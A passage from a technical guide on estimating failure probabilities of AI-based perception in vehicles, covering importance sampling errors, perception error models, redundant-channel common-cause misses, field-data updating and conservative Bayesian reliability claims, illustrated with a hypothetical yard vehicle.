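Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a small reported error. Suppose the yard vehicle also fails in extreme darkness, when Z falls below −4. This has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the true failure probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. A proposal centred on 4.75 would produce a scene that dark about once in 10¹⁸ draws. After 540 draws, the team would report a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10%. That estimate is too low by a factor of 32, and taking more draws would reduce the reported error without correcting the estimate.

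Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that a simulation can underestimate a failure probability while appearing accurate, and demonstrated this on a problem with two failure regions. A simple cross-entropy method found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, though its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. A cross-entropy method with a proposal distribution that could cover both regions gave good results, but the user had to know that it needed to cover two.

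The I-80 results may contain the same error. In seven of eight comparisons, the cross-entropy estimate was below the plain one, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. However, the comparisons are not independent because they share runs, and other problems with the weights could have the same effect. Feng and colleagues also found that one way of training their traffic caused them to underestimate the crash rate.

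Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit instead. They train a network to draw a deliberately too wide boundary around the failures, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything inside it. The guarantee holds only if every scenario more extreme than a failure also leads to failure. This is plausible when a car ahead brakes harder and harder, but doubtful for a detector, which might miss a person in moderate glare and find the same person in stronger glare that reveals an outline.

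As a simple precaution, the team can also run plain samples. If 100,000 plain runs produce only failures of the kind the team's proposal covers, the rule of three limits the probability of any missed region to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. These runs would probably have revealed the failures in darkness, but they can't confirm an estimate of one in a million.

The method can also be tested on events whose probability has already been estimated independently. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* for more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their events come from AI agents that can respond differently to the same input. The yard detector has no such randomness, so its team would have to vary the scenes instead.

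### Too many variables

Importance weights become unstable when a scenario has many variables. Suppose only brightness matters, but the computer learned the proposal from a limited sample, so the proposal also shifts 500 irrelevant variables by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Each of these shifts multiplies the average squared weight by e^(0.01). Together they multiply it by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the number of draws needed from 540 to about 95,000. If the proposal shifted every value in a 256 × 256 pixel colour image by the same amount, the factor would have more than 850 digits.

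O'Kelly and colleagues had about 500 variables and kept the weights manageable by limiting how far the proposal could move. Webb and colleagues chose splitting because importance sampling copes poorly with many variables. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the two methods for problems with many variables and several failure regions. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests driving systems, practitioners already use techniques like subset simulation and consider the large number of scenario variables a key limitation.

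### The assumed scenario distribution

Simulation estimates the failure probability under the scenario distribution that the team entered. If the standard deviation of brightness in the yard is 10% larger than assumed, the probability of exceeding the glare limit is 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and additional runs would not reveal the difference. A 10% error in the standard deviation is easy to make when nobody has recorded the most extreme scenes.

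Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution is known and warn that a mismatch with the real one could lead to overconfidence. The team can at least measure how much this assumption matters by reweighting its existing runs with a different p(x) in the numerator. This takes no new simulation as long as those runs cover the scenarios that the new distribution makes more likely. If plausible distributions give estimates between one and eight in a million, the team should report that range instead of the 10% sampling error.

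### Rendered images and perception error models

Testing a detector in simulation requires rendered images, which differ from camera images. The glare may be too regular, the lens too clean and the clothing too uniform. These differences can raise the miss rate if rendered people look unlike those in the detector's training data, or lower it if the tidy scene makes people too easy to find. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) names this lack of realism as one of two main difficulties in testing such systems by simulation, along with the number of runs that rare failures require.

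A perception error model avoids rendering. The simulator knows where every object is, and the model adds the kinds of errors that the real detector makes. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes this as

perceived scene = true scene + error

and considers sudden jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. For the yard, the model would decide at random whether the detector finds the person in each frame and how far off the reported position is. The braking software then responds to this output as if it came from the camera.

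In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for fitting error models to recorded data and used it to compare camera, laser and combined systems in a driving simulator. Innes and Ramamoorthy combined an error model with importance sampling to test automatic braking with a camera-based obstacle detector. They report accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of simulations. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an earlier argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model represents the distribution of errors well enough.

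That condition is hard to meet. If the yard team's model draws misses independently in each frame, it will almost never produce the five consecutive misses that the real detector produces in 0.4% of encounters. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) advises special care in modelling objects that the detector misses altogether, and calls for analysts to quantify the uncertainty of the estimated failure rates. The yard team's model would first sample whether an encounter is one of the 0.4%, and only then add scattered misses. It should also make encounters with five consecutive misses more common in low sun.

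An error model takes the miss rate as an input, so it can't supply the occurrence figure for the row "Person in path not detected", but it can show how often a miss leads to a collision. If collisions follow only from such misses, the estimated collision probability is at least as uncertain, in proportion, as the measured miss rate, even after a billion simulated encounters. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accidents became visibly more probable when the assumed probability of a perception failure rose from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

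### Measuring the gap to reality

For rendered images, the team can rebuild recorded encounters in the simulator with the same positions, movements and sun height, and run the detector on both versions. Suppose it does this for the 200 low-sun encounters, and the detector misses 6 people in the camera images and 2 in the rendered ones. These numbers are too small to show that the two miss rates differ. But if the simulator reproduced only one of the six real misses, that is a good reason to distrust it in low sun, even if the rates matched.

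Near misses, unlike collisions, are common enough to compare in this way. Splitting gives a simulated probability for every level, and the probabilities for the more common levels can be checked against real encounters. For example, the vehicle could drive through 3,000 encounters in the yard with a supervisor on board who can stop it.

| Level reached | Simulated probability | Expected in 3,000 encounters | Observed (invented) |
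|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 300 | 310 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.0001 to 0.000001 | 0.3 or fewer | 0 |

If the simulator were right and the encounters independent, the chance of 9 or more at the third level would be about 0.4%. The simulator is therefore too optimistic, and the gap grows with each level. An average over all encounters would hardly show this, because the simulator is almost exactly right at the first level.

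The team can replace the first three levels with the measured frequency, 9 in 3,000 or 0.3%, and use simulation only for the other three. The collision probability becomes 0.003 × 0.001, or 3 in a million. Its 95% interval is about 1.4 to 5.7 in a million, which covers only the uncertainty from having nine near misses. The factor of 0.001 still comes entirely from the simulator. If the gap keeps growing beyond the third level, the true probability is even higher, so a fault tree that uses the figure should list the measured and simulated factors separately.

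## Deriving an hourly rate for a complete perception function

The yard detector alone misses a person 0.008 times per hour. Some safety targets are as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 80,000 times lower. Developers therefore combine several sensors and models and calculate one rate for the complete perception function, including the logic that merges the outputs. Published calculations reach very low rates mainly by multiplying the error probabilities of separate channels, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

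### An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated an hourly hazard rate for a complete obstacle detection system, starting from the camera. The train runs on ordinary open track at up to 120 km/h, with no driver or staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They accept a hazard rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, the target for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

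The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so a module normally fails only if both channels miss the obstacle. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module. The hazard arises if the channels disagree and the voter handles this wrongly, or if both channels fail at once.
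2. Estimate the probability that each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Test whether the two channels err independently.
4. Calculate the module's failure probability with a stochastic model.
5. Combine three modules and convert the result to an hourly rate.

For the second step, Gleirscher and colleagues propose sorting the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if a gradual change can turn one into the other without altering the network's output along the way. Testers then draw random images of real obstacles until every class has come up at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. If class i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

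E(X) = ∫ (from 0 to ∞) [1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

It takes about 29 draws on average to see each of ten equally likely classes. The testers then suppose there is one more kind of obstacle, which the network always misses and which appears with probability p_u. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly include one. If none appears in that many draws, they conclude with a stated confidence that the original classes are complete.

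Strictly, such a result only shows that obstacles of the missed kind are rarer than p_u. Sorting the other images into classes doesn't make a rare obstacle appear sooner. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 3/p_u draws. Gleirscher and colleagues rejected plain random sampling because small probabilities require too many images, but their own test has the same minimum sample size.

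The classes provide evidence about how much of the network the test has exercised. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) developed the approach further, using the same train as their example. They analyse the network mathematically to find the classes, then estimate the remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit. They argue that testers can't justify a claim of full coverage without considering the network's internal structure.

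The third step uses an algorithm to find the pixels that each channel's answer mainly depended on. A chi-squared test, which checks for statistical dependence, then compares the two channels' pixel patterns. This is an indirect way to look for common errors. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their patterns will be related even if their errors are not. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be simpler. If each channel independently misses 4% of obstacles, 10,000 obstacle images should contain about 16 joint misses.

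### From the channels to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The stochastic model in the fourth step is a continuous-time Markov chain, which describes a system as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them. In each processing cycle, both channels record an image, interpret it and pass on the result, and the voter compares the two results. Any of these actions can go wrong. Software adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with an undetected obstacle. It keeps the channels' error probabilities as variables, so an analyst can insert measured values into the resulting function later.

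Sensor and voter faults turned out to matter very little. The module's failure probability is roughly the product of the two channels' error probabilities. Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that neither kind of image classifier gets below 2%, and they use 4% for their main example, which gives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded visibility twice a day:

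one module: (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

(The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this product.) That is over a thousand times the target. In the fifth step, the train therefore carries three modules with different software and differently trained networks, and it brakes as soon as they disagree. An obstacle goes undetected only if all three modules miss it:

three modules: (2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

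This is almost 300 times below the target. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from the tests they propose, so the 4%, the two demands a day and the independence are all assumptions. But the conclusion is not very sensitive to the first two. Assuming the six channels err independently, the train would still meet its target if each channel missed 10% of obstacles, or if the train encountered 24 obstacles an hour.

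Independence between the channels matters far more. At two demands a day, the target allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about 1.2 times per million demands, or in 1 in 33,000 of any one channel's misses. If 5% of each channel's misses were common to all six, the hazard rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is worse than the figure calculated for a single module.

All six channels also rely on cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel of a module to recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm as a degraded image and stop the train. Their expectation is plausible when no shapes are visible, but it doesn't help with a clear image of an unfamiliar obstacle. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They use ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, for the trained network's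 errors.

### When two channels miss the same person

Suppose the yard company adds a second person detector, which also misses 0.4% of encounters, and the vehicle brakes if either detector finds somebody. If p is the miss rate of each detector and β the share of its misses that have a cause common to both, then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.004 + 0.0038² ≈ 0.00021, or 0.021%. Independent detectors would both miss a person in only 0.0016% of encounters.

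| Share of misses in common | Encounters that both miss | Compared with independence | Joint misses per vehicle life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0016% | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.0056% | 3.5 times | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.021% | 13 times | 3.4 |
| 20% | 0.081% | 51 times | 13 |
| 100% | 0.4% | 250 times | 64 |

At 5%, common causes account for over 90% of the joint misses. Adding a third detector that shares those causes would still leave 0.02%, however good it was otherwise.

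*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) treats the same problem in terms of correlation. If the subsystems are independent, each of n subsystems only has to meet the nth root of the tolerable failure probability, which greatly reduces the amount of test data, even if every subsystem needs its own test set. Without independence, the covariance of the errors comes on top of the product. For two detectors with the same miss rate and an error correlation of ρ,

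P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0.05 gives the same 0.021%. It raises the failure rate thirteenfold, even though people in many fields would call a correlation that small negligible.

Two detectors can also err independently in each operating condition and still fail together more often than their overall miss rates would imply. Suppose both miss 0.1% of people by day, 0.5% at night and 3% in low sun, as in the earlier test. In low sun, both miss the same person in 0.09% of encounters. Averaged over the test's mix of conditions, the joint miss rate is 0.0067%, over four times the product of the two overall miss rates. A laser scanner that works as well in low sun as in other conditions would avoid this problem, which is the main argument for combining different types of sensor. Two camera models trained on the same images and labels can share many more weaknesses.

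A team can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same encounters. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) provides a measure called error consistency, which it tests against the hypothesis that the two observers are independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, and their separate error rates determine how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For the two yard detectors, that rate is 99.20% of encounters, and it rises only to 99.24% when 5% of misses are shared. κ is again only 0.05. For rare failures, a reviewer should therefore ask for the number of joint misses as well as any measure of agreement.

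### Three subsystems in a car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the approach of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts from a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour caused by sensing mistakes or other faults of the car. Testing the complete system directly would take over a billion hours of driving, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. The paper instead proposes combining three subsystems, based on different technologies, by majority vote. A dangerous situation goes unnoticed only if at least two of the three miss it.

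The argument doesn't require full independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses)

The constant c would be about 13 for the two yard detectors with 5% of misses in common. There are three possible pairs of subsystems, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². Dangerous false alarms add the same amount, for a total of 6cp². According to the paper, testing each subsystem separately on the order of 10⁵ examples is then enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

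If c is 1, each subsystem needs a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 hours without a failure. If c is 100, the required time rises to 2.3 million hours, which is still far less than a billion.

But the paper neither measures c nor gives it a value. Instead, it argues from the physics of the sensors that c should be low. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, whereas irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but according to the paper, the camera is likely to miss objects and the scanner is likely to report objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect a low c, but they don't establish a number. Showing from driving data alone that c is at most 1 would take about 18 billion hours without a joint miss, six times as long as the direct test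 that the argument is meant to make unnecessary.

Weast (2020), of Intel, makes a similar argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* for two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and laser scanners. Each would average 10,000 hours between failures that stop the car from following its safety rules. Weast multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours for the pair, again assuming independence.

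The calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. Multiplying two hourly rates gives a number per hour squared, so an analyst also needs a duration:

joint failure rate ≈ 2 × λ₁ × λ₂ × duration

If each failure lasts one second, the pair would average about 180 billion hours between joint failures. If each lasts five hours, perhaps because of persistent fog, the average falls to 10 million hours. Weast's 100 million hours could therefore be much too low or much too high, even if the channels are fully independent.

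### Two networks in an aircraft

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of a system that recognises airport signs using a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system could warn the pilots or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. Aviation authorities grade such functions by design assurance level, with A the most critical, and this one needs level C.

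The system runs two networks with different architectures. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from two flight simulators. A monitor compares the two outputs and blocks them if the sign classes differ or the boxes overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues measured the overlap on simulated test images, where it averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time.

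The result is an assurance level rather than a failure rate. Of 23 certification objectives, the project met 14 directly, met 4 by testing the models instead of the final code, and justified the other 5 by using two different networks and a monitor. The argument for dissimilarity is therefore as important here as in the numerical cases, but the measurements don't test it in the most important case, when both networks miss a sign. Their outputs then agree, and the monitor can only react to a disagreement. Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The 95% is an availability target, not a detection rate.

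| Derivation | Result | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and colleagues (train) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | None in the study; published reports suggest errors of at least 2% | 4% per channel, two demands a day, six independent channels |
| *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* | At most 6cp² | None | p, c |
| Weast (car) | 10⁸ hours between failures | None for the sensors | 10⁴ hours per channel, independence, no stated duration |
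| Dmitriev and colleagues (aircraft) | Level C, no rate | Overlap of outputs and precision on simulated images | That different designs rarely make the same error |

None of the four includes a count of joint misses.

### Checks for a claimed hourly rate

A reviewer can test most claims of this kind with a calculator and a few questions to the developers:

1. Recalculate the result from the printed inputs, including the units. This reveals the wrong figure for a single train module and the missing duration in the two-channel car. Weast also describes 10⁸ hours as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of 50,000 hours for humans makes it 2,000 times.
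2. Ask which inputs somebody measured, and replace each estimate with its upper confidence limit. Multiplication magnifies any error. Using 0.65% instead of 0.4% for the yard detector raises a product of two channels by a factor of 2.6 and a product of six by a factor of 18.
3. Ask how many times the channels failed together on the same inputs. Separate test sets can't answer this. To show with 95% confidence that the second yard detector misses fewer than 5% of the people whom the first one misses, the team needs 59 misses by the first detector, none of them shared. At a miss rate of 0.4%, that takes about 15,000 encounters.
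4. Calculate how large the common share can be before the function misses its target. If the answer is 1 in 33,000, as for the train, no realistic test of the channels will confirm it.
5. Multiply the error probabilities within each operating condition, and only then average over the conditions.
6. Find out what counts as one demand. The train model allows one decision per obstacle, but a real train records many images as it approaches and has to detect the obstacle early enough to stop.
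7. Follow what happens after a disagreement. If each of the train's six channels raised a false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake about every 17 hours. An operator who then relaxed the voting rule would invalidate the calculated rate.

Suppose the yard company claims a joint miss rate of 0.0016% for its two detectors, which at 2 encounters an hour means one undetected person every 31,000 hours. It ran both detectors on the same 3,000 encounters and found no joint misses. If the encounters are independent, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 0.1%, so the reviewer can accept a rate of 0.002 per hour, or one undetected person every 500 hours. The company would need about 190,000 encounters without a joint miss to support the claimed figure directly. Even one joint miss among the 3,000 would be reason to doubt the claim, because independent detectors would produce one or more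 in fewer than 5% of such tests.

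## Updating the rate from field operation

Once the yard vehicles are in service, the team can update its test results with field data, but only if someone notices the failures. Suppose the company runs 20 vehicles around the clock for 30 days, which gives 14,400 operating hours and about 28,800 encounters. At a miss rate of 0.4%, the detectors miss about 115 people. Nearly all of them step aside, and the company receives three incident reports. Dividing 3 by 14,400 gives about 0.0002 failures per hour, roughly 38 times lower than the 0.008 from the test, although the detector has not improved.

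### What the log has to contain

To estimate a failure rate, the team needs a count of failures under a fixed definition and the exposure during which they happened. Because incident reports without exposure data can't give a rate, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use them only to sort causes. They also want each event linked to its severity, the system version and any corrective action.

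*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log with an entry for every decision, including the correct ones. Each entry records the software version, the operating conditions and enough of the input to judge the decision later. In an American field trial cited in the paper, vehicles recorded data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and valid rejections.

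Judging a decision afterwards is harder if the decision changed what happened next. If a safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the analyst has to work out whether there would have been one without braking. For the yard detector, the analyst only has to determine whether a person was in the path, and the recording usually shows this even if the vehicle braked.

Silent misses are hard to find in the yard. If the detector triggers the log entries, a person it never detects is missing from both the failure count and the encounter count, so the team has to sample continuous video. Suppose reviewers watch 1,500 randomly chosen hours and find 3,000 encounters, including 15 misses. The miss rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.28% to 0.82%, which is compatible with the test result. If the software version and the mix of conditions are also the same, the team can pool the two samples,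 which gives an updated miss rate of 27 in 6,000, or 0.45%, with an interval of about 0.30% to 0.65%.

### Disengagements on California roads

Few companies publish field data that includes exposure. The best-known exception comes from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report their mileage and every disengagement (exit from autonomous mode). *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes a cleaned version of these reports for four companies.

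Pan and colleagues reanalysed the 479 disengagements in that file. Their paper is recent, but the events date from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company they assumed that the number of events in month t follows a Poisson distribution with the mean

expected events = miles driven in month t × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β shows how the rate per mile changes from month to month. A negative β means improvement. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so Pan and colleagues also calculated the dispersion φ, the ratio of observed to predicted variation. The intervals in the last column follow from their published standard errors.

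| Company | Events | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion φ | Change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo has the most events and the lowest rate, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox has far fewer events than Cruise but a rate five times as high.

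Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. Under the plain Poisson model, the standard error of β is 0.011, and the 95% interval ends almost exactly at zero. But Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that model allows. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016 and widened the interval so that it clearly includes zero. They conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress. The cars may still have improved, since a move to harder routes could have hidden an improvement.

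The correction widens the interval without explaining the extra variation, which could come from bad months, new vehicles or different routes. Recurrent-event models can examine some of these causes, because they follow each vehicle through repeated failures instead of adding up a company's monthly totals. The model in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) gives vehicle i an event rate of

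λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the vehicle's mileage at time t and λ₀(t) is a rate per mile that can rise or fall as testing continues. According to Pan and colleagues, this analysis also found improvement for some of the companies.

### Why a disengagement is not a perception failure

California's definition of a disengagement, which *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes, covers cases where the system detects a failure of the technology and cases where the test driver has to take over for safety. The failure may be in the planning software, a sensor or a data link while perception works normally. Drivers also take over just because they distrust the car. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier finding that disengagements initiated by the cars became rarer with experience while manual ones stayed frequent, and interprets this as a lack of trust.

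If neither the car nor the driver notices a missed pedestrian and no accident follows, the failure causes no disengagement and doesn't appear in the reports. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that drivers may become less attentive as the car improves. The disengagement rate could then fall partly because drivers overlook more failures. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a company judged by this rate has an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

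*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. That may be reasonable for planning tests, because disengagements are common enough to analyse, but it does not justify using the rate in a worksheet row about missed people. Suppose a supervisor accompanies a yard vehicle for 1,000 hours and presses the stop button 40 times. Reviewers find that 5 of these stops followed a missed person, and the video shows 3 more misses that the supervisor overlooked. Counting every stop as a failure would give 0.04 failures per hour, but the 8 misses give a rate of 0.008 per hour.

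### How little failure-free operation proves

Suppose the yard company reports 100,000 operating hours without a collision. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is 3 in 100,000 per hour. One collision would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 100,000. The yard vehicle's operating life is 8,000 hours, so establishing even the modest limit of 3 in 100,000 takes more hours than twelve vehicles would accumulate over their full operating lives.

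If the company instead claimed 100,000 hours without a missed person, that would be hard to believe. At the measured rate, the detectors should have missed about 800 people in that time, so probably nobody was checking for misses.

According to Braband and Schäbe, a "proven in use" argument requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the rule of three, these correspond to failure-rate limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The SIL 1 figure is stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁵ quoted earlier, for which 300,000 hours would be enough. Even 300,000 hours would take 20 vehicles about 21 months of uninterrupted operation.

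Kalra and Paddock calculated in a 2016 RAND study how far self-driving cars would have to drive on public roads to prove their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

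Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about flight software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini that year. Past success is also weak evidence of future reliability at these levels. An analyst who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, and then observes 100,000 hours without a failure, should expect only a 50% chance of another 100,000 failure-free hours.

All these figures assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad found that if an assessor has some doubt about this, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a long run without errors can also come from a system that errs often in conditions it hasn't met for a while. A hundred thousand hours in the yard during summer could be such a run.

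### Adding a stated prior belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before it enters service, and Bayesian inference lets them update this prior belief with field data. When the data contain few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the probability the prior assigns to each possible rate, and nobody can fully justify those probabilities.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only two statements:

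- With probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The failure rate can't be lower than some very small limit, since even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst.

Many different priors fit these statements. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, and no failure has occurred, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n failure-free miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

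θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to one hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

The result can be criticized for depending mostly on the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, so the drive alone is weak evidence that the car is safer. Here it only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

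The yard company's claim of at most 3 collisions per 100,000 hours shows the same effect. Suppose the goal is again a hundred times lower, perhaps because a separate laser scanner can stop the vehicle.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Collision-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 173,000 |
| 50% | 99,000 |
| 80% | 52,000 |
| 90% | 25,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

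Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but they say that how to support a strong enough prior remains unsolved. The method's advantage is that a reviewer can see the belief and challenge it, whereas a conventional prior may contain assumptions made for mathematical convenience. A reviewer should ask for the result at several values of θ and accept a high θ only with evidence about the subsystem.

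The method requires much more driving after a failure. For a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, one fatality raises the distance needed to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that weights all rates equally. The result depends heavily on the assumed lower limit for the fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have a fatality, so the one fatality counts heavily against the car. With a lower limit of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles.

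The detail in the log also affects how much confidence an assessor can claim after an error. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log shows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, the monitor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log shows only that an error happened, about a thousandth as many seem to be enough, so an assessor with the less detailed log can be too optimistic even when using the worst prior. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest value.

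### When old hours count for a new model

Read strictly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test miles to come from the same software version that the reliability claim covers. A company that retrains its detector every month would never accumulate many test miles on any one version.

In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence can count if the assessor has a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million fatality-free miles:

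| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is counterintuitive, but it happens because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the old version and has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse. Even 80% confidence needs some justification for a retrained network, which may have new weaknesses.

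*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an unchanged car as winter turns to summer. In its example, adverse conditions fall from 14% to 9% of scenarios, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Its argument also works only from harder conditions to easier ones, so the yard's summer hours can't support a winter rate this way.

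Extrapolating a trend across software versions does not replace field data from the current version. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight software reliability growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements recorded over 51 months. These models predict the next failure from the intervals between earlier ones. After correcting the models for their past forecasting errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because a bad update would not affect the forecast until the next failure.

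The yard team can do better by replaying recorded encounters through the new detector. Suppose it has 10,000 labelled field encounters, of which the old detector missed 40. The new one misses 25, including 10 people whom the old one found. The new miss rate is 0.25%, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 0.37%, and the team needs to investigate the 10 new misses before release. The old version's recordings can count as evidence for the new one, unlike its operating hours, but only if the developers kept them out of training. Teams are often tempted to train on the 40 encounters that the old detector missed. Replay also can't show how the vehicle would have moved if it had braked at a different moment.

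### When drift should reopen the rating

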